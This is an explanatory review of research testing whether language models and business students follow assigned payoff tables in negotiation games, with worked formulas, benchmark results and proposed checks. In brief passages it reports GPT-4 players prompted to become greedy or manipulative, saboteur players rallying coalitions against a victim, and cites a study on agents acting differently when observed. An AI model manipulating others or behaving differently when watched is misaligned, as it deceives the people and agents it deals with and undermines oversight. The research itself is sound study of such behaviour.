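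The same benchmark shows that a model can stay above its threshold without accurately reporting what a deal is worth to it. In the games with several terms, each model had to report the value of the final deal to itself. GPT-5.2 was right every time and GPT-5 was right 99.6 per cent of the time, but Grok-3 was right only 15.3 per cent of the time, Gemini-2.5-Flash 12.0 per cent and GPT-4.1 5.4 per cent. Yet GPT-4.1 met its threshold in 96.8 per cent of its deals in those games. It could evidently tell roughly which deals were good, and that was usually enough to meet the threshold.

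A model with only a rough sense of its payoffs may still reveal its top priority through its choices, but it could easily reverse the order of two issues of similar value. Its choices would then not match the table used as ground truth.

Arithmetic errors did not visibly hurt the models' bargaining results much. Across 3,270 deals, the side that calculated its payoff more accurately did not tend to take a larger share of the gain. But the analysis included only deals that left both sides better off than their fallbacks, so it excluded the cases in which miscalculation did the most harm.

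Prompting a model to plan before it speaks can make its arithmetic worse. Zhu and colleagues also tested each model in a set-up where it privately tracked the offers and planned its next move before speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.0 to 56.8 per cent, and GPT-4.1 met its threshold in 89.6 per cent of deals with several terms, down from 96.8. The researchers suspect that the added text made it harder for weaker models to keep track of the numbers. The set-up still helped many models find better deals. When Grok-3 negotiated with a copy of itself, its share of the largest possible joint gain rose from 85 to 96 per cent.

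### Students and models with the same tables

People also fall short of what their tables allow, so a fair test compares the models with people. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business students negotiate the job offer when they finished a negotiation course. The students received course credit and feedback, and could win money in a lottery. On average, their deals produced 87.4 per cent of the largest possible joint gain over the two fallbacks.

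Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0 per cent of the possible gain, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 also did significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse, with Gemini-2.5-Flash lowest at 75.4 per cent. A pair could hardly score as high as GPT-5 did, game after game, unless its choices depended on both payoff tables. The low scores are harder to interpret, because both sides may have followed their own tables but failed to discover what the other side wanted, as people often do.

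GPT-5 also negotiated directly with students. In 68 sessions on the sale of a small property, where only the price had to be settled, it took 60.3 per cent of the gain on average. It always played the buyer, which may explain part of its advantage. In 40 sessions of a job negotiation with several terms, students who had just been coached on that kind of problem took 53.8 per cent, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

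In two-party games, the strongest models of 2025 pursued their assigned payoffs about as effectively as trained students did. Models face more obstacles to doing so in group games, partly because the prompts often include goals other than earning points.

### A second objective in the prompt

In the formula that Abdelnabi and colleagues use for a player's aim, the player adds up everyone's scores after multiplying each by a weight. A simplified version shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose that the developer in the building-site game values each point of another player's score at *θ* points of its own, and guesses the other scores correctly. Among the deals that give it at least 50 points, it looks for the highest value of

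own score + *θ* × (residents' score + city's score).

A high tower, a small park and no quota comes to 100 + 20*θ*. A high tower, a large park and a quota comes to 50 + 170*θ*, which is larger when *θ* is above one third. No other deal that the developer could accept ever beats both, so at that point the developer switches directly from a deal worth 100 points to itself to one worth 50. A slight change in the weight it gives the others can therefore change its proposals substantially while its payoff table stays the same.

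Abdelnabi and colleagues found that instructions, such as telling a player to "not care about being fair", could make GPT-4 players greedy or manipulative. The instructions also affected players who hadn't received them. Compromising players sometimes conceded more to a greedy one, and a saboteur could draw others into a coalition against its victim. A player's concessions may therefore reflect another player's prompt as well as its own payoff table.

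The role instructions in the repeated game conflict with the points more subtly. Sarker and colleagues ask every honest player for the highest possible score, but they also tell hard bargainers to reject, by default, any deal that "merely scrapes past" their standard, and tell the other honest players to take a good deal instead of chasing a perfect one. In about 90 per cent of the failed Gemini-2.5-Flash games in which players kept trust records, an honest player at least once proposed a deal that met all four honest players' thresholds, but a single hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting it down.

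The players' private reasoning shows that factors outside the payoff table influenced these votes. One Grok-4.1-Fast player rejected a proposal because it distrusted the proposer, even though it had noted that the proposal was worth 77 points to it, compared with 67 for no deal. A Gemini-2.5-Flash player reasoned that its low trust in the proposer made a deal "objectively bad for me". A deal is worth the same points whoever proposes it. Voting no out of distrust isn't necessarily a mistake, since it can be sensible to hold out for a better offer, but such a vote is weak evidence about the deal's points.

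A few sentences of advice can change how often players reach agreement. In the games with one hard bargainer, the researchers gave Grok-4.1-Fast players the same trust scores with and without an explanation of how to use them. The explanation included a warning that waiting for a persistent blocker might leave them worse off than settling with trusted players. Adding the explanation raised the agreement rate by between 16.5 and 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the players had formed their trust scores. Similar advice made no clear difference to Gemini-2.5-Flash. The score sheets were the same throughout, so an agreement rate reflects the advice and the model's response to it as well as the payoffs.

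The supply-contract study found comparable effects on how two parties divide a gain. Liang and Xu told each model how quickly a contract's value would shrink with delay. Among the factors they varied, these stated levels of patience explained 90 per cent of the variation in the split. The buyer's average share also varied by provider. When models negotiated with copies of themselves under a common prompt, it was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. All of these splits could occur without any model disregarding its profit. But the same payoffs can lead to quite different deals, and a lopsided deal is poor evidence of which side wanted more.

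### Estimating the weight on other players' scores

A researcher can also use a model's choices to infer how much weight it seems to give other players. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, did this with Google's Gemini Pro in a game between two firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and higher total output lowers the profit on every unit. If the firms produce *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, firm 1 earns *x*<sub>1</sub>(15 − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>). When each firm maximises its own profit given the other's output, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produced 3.75 instead, each would earn about 28.1.

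Now suppose that firm 1 adds *θ* times the other firm's profit to its own. Its best choice satisfies

15 − 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> − *θx*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and therefore *θ* = (15 − 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)/*x*<sub>2</sub>.

Both models began with an output of 5, which gives a weight of zero. In the second round one cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5, which gives the first a weight of (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. By the fifth round both produced 3.75, and the weight had reached 1, as if each firm valued the other's profit as much as its own. The weight fell to 0.6 near the end of the game and to zero in the last round.

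Yao and colleagues found much reasoning about fairness in the models' written working and think it central to the cooperation. The fall in cooperation in the last round suggests a more selfish explanation, since a firm that valued the other's profit would have no reason to stop then, but one that cooperated to earn more later would. When the prompt asked only for the highest profit in the current round, the models didn't cooperate at all. The high weights in the middle rounds may therefore describe a strategy for maximising the model's own total, in which case the model was fully complying with its assigned payoffs.

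The estimates have other weaknesses. The full formula includes a second weight, for keeping one's output close to the other firm's, and a single choice cannot determine both weights. When the researchers made the other firm overproduce, the model raised its own output. They explained this by setting the weight on the other firm's profit to zero and solving for the second weight, but other combinations of weights would have fitted equally well. At least one of their prompts, written for a different game, also urged the model to cooperate and explained how. The games were small illustrations, more useful for showing how the method works than for estimating how much weight models generally give to others.

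In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in three games that end after one exchange, so future rounds can't explain any cooperation. In one of the games, two players choose in turn whether to cooperate, and the second player earns more by refusing, whatever the first has done. The researchers report that models without special training cooperated too much and responded only weakly to incentives.

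They then trained copies of GPT-4o on a small set of examples with calculated answers. Some copies learned to choose what a purely selfish player would, and others to give weight to whether a choice would be right if everyone made it. The effects lasted and carried over to a game in which two firms repeatedly set prices. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish version charged the price that economic theory predicts for competing firms, while ordinary GPT-4o charged slightly more. When the prompt hinted at collusion, ordinary GPT-4o came close to the price a monopolist would set. Its prices also changed more between the two prompts than those of either trained version. Since a modest amount of training could strengthen compliance with the payoffs, ordinary GPT-4o's weak compliance was not simply an inability to follow them.

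### Would higher stated stakes help?

Paying people more can reduce their errors, so a researcher might try telling a model that each point is worth $100 instead of $1. This would change only the prompt, because the model isn't paid in either case. A fully compliant model should ignore the difference, since multiplying a whole table by 100 doesn't change which deals are better.

If the choices stay the same, the model may be following its table closely or ignoring it completely. If they change, the large sum may have prompted more careful calculation, or the model may have drawn on an association from training, such as that people act more cautiously with large amounts of money. A more useful test changes the payoffs relative to one another. If the developer's 30 points for a small park became 60, the park would be worth more than the high tower, and a developer that follows its table should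 start giving up the tower to keep the park small.

### Groups that resemble people on average

Researchers sometimes judge models by whether a group of them behaves like a group of people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people in a network chose each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. A player earned 7 units from each cooperating neighbour by cooperating and 10 by defecting, but nothing from a defecting neighbour either way. Defecting therefore never earned a player less than cooperating within a round, though cooperating might encourage neighbours to cooperate later.

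Nine openly available models, given the same payoffs on a grid of 625 players, cooperated at widely different rates. Versions of a model altered to stop refusing requests also behaved differently from the originals. Training affected how the models responded to the same table.

Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the rest of the study. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Individual models, however, behaved much less like individual people. On the grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals, while the models averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. On a less regular network, the standard deviations were much closer, at 15 points for the models and 16 for people. Replacing a fifth of the models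 with players who chose at random improved the match in some respects, but the models still responded differently from people to their neighbours' latest choices.

The same average can result from very different degrees of compliance with the assigned payoffs. If a group cooperates 30 per cent of the time, every player may be cooperating in about three rounds out of ten, or most may be defecting in every round while a few nearly always cooperate. Similarly, models in a negotiation benchmark may reach agreement as often as people do, but some of those agreements may depend on players who accepted deals below their thresholds. A researcher can find these cases only by comparing each player's votes with that player's own payoff table.

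## How can one tell whether the table governs a player's choices?

Suppose the developer in the building-site game proposes a high tower, a large park and a hiring quota. This deal gives the developer 50 points. Dropping the quota would give the developer 70 points and still meet everyone's threshold, so the proposal is a mistake according to the payoff table.

If the developer made the proposal because it cares about the other players, the choice shows roughly how much. Let *λ* be the number of its own points that the developer would give up for one more point to the others, the weight that appeared earlier as *θ*. The residents and the city get 170 points between them with the quota and 110 without it, so the developer prefers the quota if

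50 + 170*λ* > 70 + 110*λ*, and therefore *λ* > 1/3.

But the developer may instead have added up its points wrongly, obeyed an instruction to compromise, or wanted a safer agreement. Without the quota, the residents and the city get exactly their threshold scores and might refuse, while with it they clear their thresholds by 10 and 50 points. Whether this caution makes sense depends on what the developer gets if the talks fail. If it gets 50 points, the quota deal gains it nothing, and it should risk a refusal. If it gets nothing, a certain 50 points is better on average than a chance of 70 only if that chance is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

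A researcher can separate these explanations by asking the developer to score both deals and then letting it choose between them privately. No player can refuse the chosen deal, which takes effect for all three.

| Reason for proposing the quota | Scores both deals correctly? | Private choice | Private choice without the instruction to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | no | either | either |
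| Safer agreement | yes | no quota | no quota |
| Instruction to compromise | yes | quota | no quota |
| Concern for the others | yes | quota | quota |

### Mistakes that look like preferences

Charles Plott, who had run the blackboard committees in the 1970s, later showed how easily a mistake can pass for an unusual preference. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave people a card they could redeem for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenters then drew a random price between $0 and $8. Anyone who had asked for less than the random price sold the card at that price, and everyone else redeemed it. The best asking price is $2. Someone who asks for $3 will redeem the card for $2 when the random price is $2.50, and so miss out on 50 cents.

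In *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) report that only 41 of 245 people in Cason and Plott's experiment chose the best asking price for a card with an induced value of $2. Asking prices tended to be too high and depended partly on the top of the price range, which should have made no difference. Cason and Plott could tell that the high prices were errors because they had set the card's value. If the object had been a mug, the same prices would have looked like the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Many people may have thought that sellers receive their own asking price, which would make it sensible to ask for more than $2. With practice and feedback, the share who missed the best price by more than 5 cents fell only from 83 to 69 per cent.

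Bartling and colleagues then tested whether the endowment effect would disappear among people who understood the task. They gave 139 participants in Zurich a list of 21 possible prices for a card worth 8.50 francs, showing what each choice would pay. Participants had to work out their own payoff at every price before continuing, and earned 2 francs if they got all 21 right on the first attempt. This time 71 per cent priced the card correctly. They then priced a box of chocolates the same way, and buyers valued it at 4.78 francs on average and sellers at 8.62. Among the 81 people who had passed every check, the gap was smaller but still large, with buyers at 4.63 francs and sellers at 7.65.

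Confusion therefore can't fully explain the effect, although it may have added to it, since the gap was widest among those who had failed a check. In the version published in 2015, Bartling and colleagues conclude more cautiously that such a gap can arise without confusion. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly reproduced Cason and Plott's results but concluded that the misunderstanding that fits those results cannot also explain people's choices in closely related tasks.

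A negotiation researcher can use the Zurich design by testing comprehension first and then looking separately at the players who pass. The test should cover the rules as well as the arithmetic, for example by asking what happens if one player refuses. Nearly three in ten people made a choice that cost them money even when the display was clear and the "table" was a single number, and a sheet with five issues leaves more room for error.

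With language models, the researcher can put the questions to a separate copy so that the check doesn't affect the game. This matters because drawing attention to payoffs can change behaviour. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories based on two classic games. On average across 14 models, the rate of self-interested equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the rate of choices that gave the best total outcome fell by 10.6 points. People can't be copied, so a researcher may prefer to test them after the game or test a separate group.

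Passing such a check shows only that a player could have followed the table. Yao and colleagues report that most models can work out the most profitable response when the prompt asks for it, but their models often chose a different one when the goal was total profit over many rounds.

### Choosing with nobody to persuade

A researcher can ask players to choose between deals in private, where they have no tactical reason to depart from the table. This works with both people and models. In the simplest test, one deal gives the player fewer points than the other and is no better for anyone else. A player who often picks that deal is either not reading the table or not using it.

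Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran a similar test with investments. Twelve models chose between options described by their average return and their risk. They almost never chose an option with both a lower return and a higher risk, and they ranked the options consistently. But moving an option within the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, as could adding a third option that nobody should want. These effects changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. In a negotiation, they should therefore rarely change a choice between deals 20 points apart, but they may change one between deals 2 points apart. Because the models had to answer with a single letter, they also could not reason in writing, which might have reduced the errors.

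However, private choices may not predict how a model plays. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three openly available models 15 sets of one-off choices and then had them play three games about shared resources. In the one-off choices, with no instructions about what to value, the models cared about their partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in all three games they gave it almost no weight. A developer that behaved this way would accept the quota in private but drop it in the negotiation, and an estimate of *λ* from its private choices would be badly wrong. The one-off choices mostly came from standard psychology and economics tests, though, and some involved environmental causes. Choices between the actual deals in a negotiation may predict play better.

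To find out whether a player is obeying an instruction to compromise, the researcher can remove the instruction and run the test again. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) added explicit payoffs to existing negotiation games and removed instructions about strategy, such as permission to make unsupported claims, because those instructions could distort comparisons between settings.

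Abels and colleagues told models in plain language what to value, then estimated what they did value. The estimates reflected large differences in the instructions but not small ones. On a scale from 0 (only one's own payoff matters) to 1 (only the partner's does), models told to be selfish averaged 0.05 in the games, and those told to be selfless averaged 0.93. But when the instructions implied that money should carry a third or a half of the total weight, the estimates were nearly the same, at 0.47 and 0.48 respectively. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another, so a model that adopts an assigned preference in one game may not do so in the next.

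Private choices also can't expose a player who follows its table when alone but agrees to almost anything in a group. Detecting that requires a game in which no deal is acceptable, like the one Zhu and colleagues used to screen models. A player who refuses everything would also pass, so the researcher needs a matching game in which agreement is possible. The building-site game can be set up both ways. One deal is feasible when the developer's threshold rises to 55, and none is feasible when the residents' threshold also rises to 65. Players who follow their tables can agree in the first version and should walk away in the second. With human players, the fallbacks must pay real money, because otherwise walking away costs nothing.

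### The table or the story?

A player in the developer role who argues for a high tower may be following its payoff table or acting as developers usually do. In the building-site game, the table matches usual developer behavior on every issue, so ordinary play cannot show which one the player is following. The six-party game has a similar problem because its role descriptions suggest much the same preferences as its score sheets.

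One remedy is to swap tables between roles while keeping the story the same. Suppose the developer receives the residents' table, which gives 30 points for a low tower, 60 for a large park and 10 for a quota, with a threshold of 60. A player who follows the table will push hardest for the park, while one who follows the story will keep asking for a tall tower. The role descriptions must not mention preferences, or the prompt will contradict itself and a model could reasonably follow either part. The test also works with people, although some may find it odd that a developer dislikes tall buildings and start to wonder what the experiment is about.

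Zhu and colleagues had every model face every other model six times in each role, and their ranking formula corrects for the advantages of a role and of speaking first. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but each table always comes with the same story, so the results can't show whether a model was following the table or the story.

Another remedy is to replace the meaningful names with neutral ones, such as "issue 1, option B". Political scientists did this with people when they gave their committees a blackboard without labels. Names can strongly affect language models' choices. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Three large models released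 in 2024 cooperated in all 50 rounds when they had to answer without reasoning. They still cooperated when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but stopped when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels.

The rescaling test alone couldn't have exposed this, since rescaling wouldn't change the choices of a player who follows the payoffs either. Even with neutral labels, the models weren't good at following payoffs. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, the best of the four models tested came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent, and the worst never did.

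A player's choices can also depend on how the options are described. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call two descriptions payoff-equivalent if renaming the options turns one into the other without changing any payoff. They reanalysed an earlier experiment, reading the results off its published charts. GPT-4 never cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma described as a business meeting, but cooperated about 99 per cent of the time when the same game was described as a conversation between friends. They score a model on how little its choices change between descriptions. The older GPT-3.5 scored best, mainly because it seldom cooperated under either description. A model that ignored the payoffs could get a perfect score, so researchers should also check that choices change when the payoffs change.

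*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) keeps the payoffs and the player's persona fixed and describes the options in the usual game-theory terms, in moral terms, or in terms of risk.

Even single-letter labels can influence a player's choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models favoured particular action letters, and still did when the researchers changed the order. In a *GT-HarmBench* game where two players had to pick the same option without communicating, shuffling the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points. Researchers should therefore vary both the labels and their order, so that no label or position always has the higher payoff.

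### A model of imperfect choice

The tests so far change one thing at a time. A random-choice model combines their results and allows for the fact that players don't always choose what they prefer. Give each deal *x* a value

*V*(*x*) = *β*·*S*<sub>own</sub>(*x*) + *α*·*S*<sub>others</sub>(*x*) + *γ*·*L*(*x*),

where *S*<sub>own</sub> is the player's own score, *S*<sub>others</sub> is the others' total, and *L* is the number of options in the deal that fit the role's story. For the developer, these are a high tower, a small park and no quota. If there are *n* deals to choose from, the probability of choosing *x* is

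*P*(*x*) = (1 − *ε*) × exp *V*(*x*) / (the sum of exp *V*(*y*) over all *n* deals *y*) + *ε*/*n*.

The coefficient *β* measures how strongly the player's own points affect the choice. If *β* is 0.1, a 20-point advantage multiplies the odds of choosing a deal by e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. The coefficient *α* measures the same effect for the others' points, and *λ* is the ratio *α*/*β*. A positive *γ* means the story attracts the player regardless of points. The share of choices that the player makes at random is *ε*.

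Suppose a developer with *β* = 0.1 cares only about its own points and never chooses at random, so *α*, *γ* and *ε* are all zero. If its only options are the 70-point deal and the 50-point deal with the quota, it will still pick the quota 12 per cent of the time. A single such choice is therefore compatible with a completely selfish player.

Repeating the same choice many times doesn't solve the problem. If *ε* is zero, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the quota is

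−20*β* + 60*α* − *γ*.

This is one equation with three unknowns, however precisely the researcher measures the odds. The researcher can get the other equations by changing the payoffs. The percentages below are invented.

| Payoffs in the private choice | Log-odds of choosing the quota | Chooses the quota |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original tables | −20*β* + 60*α* − *γ* = 1 | 73% |
| Developer gets 40 points for no quota instead of 20 | −40*β* + 60*α* − *γ* = −1 | 27% |
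| City gets 70 points for the quota instead of 50 | −20*β* + 80*α* − *γ* = 2 | 88% |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 20*β* = 2, so *β* is 0.1. Subtracting the first from the third gives 20*α* = 1, so *α* is 0.05. The first equation then makes *γ* zero. This developer values each point the others receive half as much as one of its own, and the story does not affect its choices. For the third test, the researcher has to show the developer the city's points, which the negotiation would normally hide, because otherwise the developer can respond only to its guesses about them.

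The formula suits language models unusually well. As Buchanan and Foster point out, a model picks each piece of text by a rule of this form, using internal scores in place of *V*. A researcher can read those scores in an openly available model and get the probabilities from a single run, but has to repeat the question many times with a closed one. People get bored or remember their earlier answers, so a researcher can rarely collect enough choices from one person to estimate all the coefficients, and may have to estimate averages for a group.

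In a real negotiation, a player also has to guess what the others will do. Abels and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each model with a programmed partner and telling it the partner's rule. Their version of the formula has weights for inequality and the environment, and it allows for players who repeat their last move, discount the future or look only one step ahead. Without such terms, a player who plans badly could appear selfish.

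A formula with this many terms can fit almost anything, so researchers should test it on choices they didn't use to fit it. Abels and colleagues used three quarters of their scenarios to estimate the weights and the rest to test them. They also compared freely estimated weights with weights fixed at the values the instructions implied. The same comparison would work for a payoff table, with one version of the formula using only the player's own points (*α* and *γ* set to zero) and another estimating all the coefficients. There is little reason to think that anything except the table matters if the full version predicts new choices no better, but if it predicts them much better, the table is incomplete as ground truth.

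### What a study should publish

A study that uses its tables as an answer key should publish at least the following, for each model or group of people:

- the complete tables, thresholds and instructions, including what players get if the talks fail and any sentence about fairness, compromise or tactics;
- how often players scored deals from the game correctly and understood the voting rule, when asked outside the negotiation;
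- how often they chose the higher-scoring deal in private, with large and small differences in points reported separately;
- how often they walked away when no deal was acceptable, and how often they agreed in a matching game where one was;
- what changed when the tables swapped roles, and when neutral labels in varying order replaced the names;
- how often each player's proposals and votes in the actual games were below their own threshold.

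Researchers who drop the players that fail these checks should report the results with and without those players. Researchers who skip a check can at least say so. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, states that its main experiment always listed the options as A and B, in that order, and never reran the key games with the labels swapped.

How strict the checks need to be depends on what the answer key is for. If readers only have to name a player's top priority, the checks need to show only that the player reliably gives up other issues to get it. If readers have to estimate the points for each issue, the player's choices must also respond to fairly small changes in those points. A model whose choices barely change when an issue's weight rises from a third to a half could still pass the check for top priority, but it would not be suitable for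 estimating points.

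## How well does AI recover the tables from the conversation?

If players follow their payoff tables, a reader can try to reconstruct a player's table from what that player said and offered. The reader is usually a language model and is sometimes one of the negotiators. Its measured accuracy depends partly on how the researcher scores the reconstruction.

### Four ways to mark a guess

Suppose the developer gets 50 points for a high tower, 30 for a small park and 20 for no hiring quota, and three readers guess these values.

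| Reader | Guess for tower / park / no quota | Names the top priority? | Rank correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 / 6 / 4 | yes | 1 | 811 |
| Ben | 35 / 40 / 25 | no | 0.33 | 117 |
| Carl | 33⅓ / 33⅓ / 33⅓ | no | 0 | 156 |

Top-priority accuracy is how often a reader names the issue that is worth most to the player. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs of issues in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Ben has two pairs right and one wrong, so he scores (2 − 1)/3.

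The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between the guessed numbers and the true ones. Anna's error is (40² + 24² + 16²)/3. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so Carl, who has learnt nothing about the developer, scores better than Anna, who has the ranking right.

Anna knows which issues the developer would give up for which, so she could propose sensible trades. But she would misjudge the developer's votes. She thinks a high tower with a large park and a quota is worth 90 points to the developer, when it is worth 50 and only just reaches the threshold. A reader needs the threshold as well as the points to predict votes. The simplest way to score a guessed threshold is to take its difference from the true one, so a guess of 30 for a threshold of 50 has an error of 20.

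### Dividing books and firewood

Two collections of negotiations between people are standard in this research. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes both and uses them as training games. In Deal or No Deal (2017), two players divide a pile of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pile is always worth 10 points to each. In CaSiNo (2021), two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each camper has a private ranking of the three supplies, and a package is worth 5 points if its type ranks first, 4 if second and 3 if last.

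A camper's order of priority therefore determines the whole table. In Deal or No Deal, the reader also has to work out how much each item is worth, because a hat might be worth nothing to one player and half the pile's total value to another.

NegotiationToM, a set of questions built on the CaSiNo conversations, asks what each camper wants, what each believes the other wants, and what they intend by their remarks. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) explain in *XToM* that an answer about wants or beliefs counts only if the high, medium and low priorities are all correct. This standard is strict, since a reader who always identified the top priority but guessed the order of the other two would be right only half the time.

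Chan and colleagues had people correct machine translations of 300 of these conversations into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. The ten language models they tested generally scored differently in different languages. The campers revealed the same things in every version, so the differences in score came from the models, unless the corrected translations still differed in some way that mattered.

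### Reading six players at once

Payoff tables are harder to recover from group conversations, and Konishi and colleagues designed a method for the six-party game. In their version of the game, the thresholds leave only 21 of the 720 deals feasible, and only 3 of those suit all six players.

For each opponent, a program starts with 86,400 candidate tables. Each table combines one of 120 sets of weights (one set per possible ranking of the five issues) with one of 720 combinations of straight-line preferences over the options.

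When the opponent makes an offer, the program works out how likely the offer would be under each candidate. It expects players to lower their targets gradually, so an offer is most likely under a candidate that gives it a score close to the current target:

*P*(offer | table) is proportional to exp(−(score − target)² / 2*σ*²),

where *σ* sets how quickly the probability falls as the score moves away from the target.

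A language model then turns the opponent's remarks into simple signals, such as a preference for one option or a claim that one issue matters more than another. The program calculates how likely each signal would be under each candidate, assuming that a player is more likely to mention an issue the more weight it has. After every turn, it multiplies the two probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate.

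Suppose the developer's table has only two candidates, 50/30/20 and 50/20/30, and the program assigns them equal probability. It also assumes the developer will aim for 90 points. The developer proposes a high tower, a small park and a quota, and says the park is important to it.

| | Table 50/30/20 | Table 50/20/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the offer | 80 | 70 |
| Relative likelihood of the offer (*σ* = 10) | 0.61 | 0.14 |
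| Likelihood of mentioning the park | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.182 | 0.027 |
| New belief | 87% | 13% |

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, for a given table, what a player says is independent of what it offers. But players often explain the offer they have just made, so the program may count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The instructions for extracting signals add to this risk because the language model must give at least one signal for every player and include unstated preferences it can infer from the conversation and the rules. The program can therefore gain confidence about a player who has said almost nothing.

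Konishi and colleagues ran 500 games with each method, using GPT-4.1 for all six players. The table shows the errors of the company leading the project, and the agreement rates from games in which every player used the method.

| Method | Mean squared error | Final deal suits all six | Final deal suits at least five, including both veto holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | – | 37% | 76% |
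| Language model guesses the scores directly | 163 | 32% | 69% |
| Bayesian, from offers alone | 189 | 56% | 92% |
| Bayesian, from offers and talk | 159 | 62% | 89% |

Adding the talk to the offers lowered the error from 189 to 159, but both errors are large. An error of 159 corresponds to a typical miss of about 12.6 points, and the average option on the five opponents' sheets is worth only about 10.5. Guessing 10 points for every option, without reading the negotiation, would give an error of about 189 if every option counts equally. By this measure, the estimates from offers alone were no better than a constant guess, and the estimates from offers and talk were about 16 per cent better.

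Part of the problem may be that the program's candidates include only one set of weights per ranking, so it can't closely fit both the environmental group and the mayor. The environmental group's sheet gives at most 55 points on one issue, 45 on another and nothing on the remaining three, while the mayor's maximums are 40, 24, 14, 12 and 10. The program's error for the environmental group was 324 from offers alone and 201 when it also used the talk. The language model's direct guesses had a much lower error, 129, though a model may be able to guess this player's priorities from its role alone.

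More accurate estimates didn't always lead to more agreement. Direct guessing was nearly as accurate as the full method, yet players agreed less often with it than with no estimates. The estimates from offers alone had the largest errors but still raised unanimous agreement from 37 to 56 per cent. The full method raised it to 62 per cent, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the six points between these two methods about one time in twenty.

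Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method helped because it was about equally accurate for every player. But the estimates from offers alone worked almost as well, even though their accuracy varied the most across players of the three methods. Perhaps those estimates resembled Anna's guess, with the issues in roughly the right order but the amounts wrong. That would increase the squared error but might not matter much when making proposals. A rank correlation for each method would help test this.

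Konishi and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption that players speak sincerely by giving a player's words less weight when they conflict with its offers. That would catch a developer who says it cares most about the quota but keeps conceding it. A developer whose offers matched its bluff would still fool the program, though this is riskier because somebody might accept one of the offers.

### The same conversation with a different reader

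To separate a reader's own errors from those that the conversation causes, Li and colleagues had language models from two families negotiate in pairs 160 times over job offers and supplier contracts with five issues each. In half of the negotiations, the players had to describe their priorities truthfully; in the rest, they could misrepresent them. The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a single model 2,880 questions about them, changing one detail at a time.

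When the model read a transcript from one negotiator's position, it correctly named the other's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess. The rank correlation between its ranking of the issues and the true one was 0.49, so it put about seven and a half of the ten pairs of issues in the right order on average, compared with five for a random ranking. It did much worse on thresholds, with guesses off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Every threshold was 30, so always guessing 50 would have been off by only 20.

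The model's confidence was little help in spotting its mistakes, averaging 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the top priority was right and 0.52 when it was wrong. The model did about as well when it read the negotiation as an outside analyst (53.8 per cent) as when it took part.

The 15-point change in accuracy described earlier came from this outside analyst, which had its own payoff table for similar deals. Because the analyst hadn't taken part in the negotiation, the researchers could change its table without contradicting anything in the transcript. It correctly named a negotiator's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when its table matched the negotiator's, and 51.6 per cent of the time when its table was the inverse.

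Since only the analyst model's own table had changed, the model must sometimes have attributed that table's priorities to the negotiator, an error psychologists call projection. When the two tables match, projection produces the right answer by accident.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how often this happened. Suppose the model reports its own top priority in a share *q* of cases, and in the rest it reads the transcript and is right with probability *a*. Then

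(1 − *q*)*a* + *q* = 0.666 with the matching table, and

(1 − *q*)*a* = 0.516 with the inverted one.

Subtracting gives *q* = 0.15, so on this account the model projected about one time in seven, and *a* is then about 0.61. These values also fit the original result of 51.2 per cent. The two negotiators in a pair never had the same top priority, so a reader in one negotiator's position who projected would always have been wrong, as with the inverted table.

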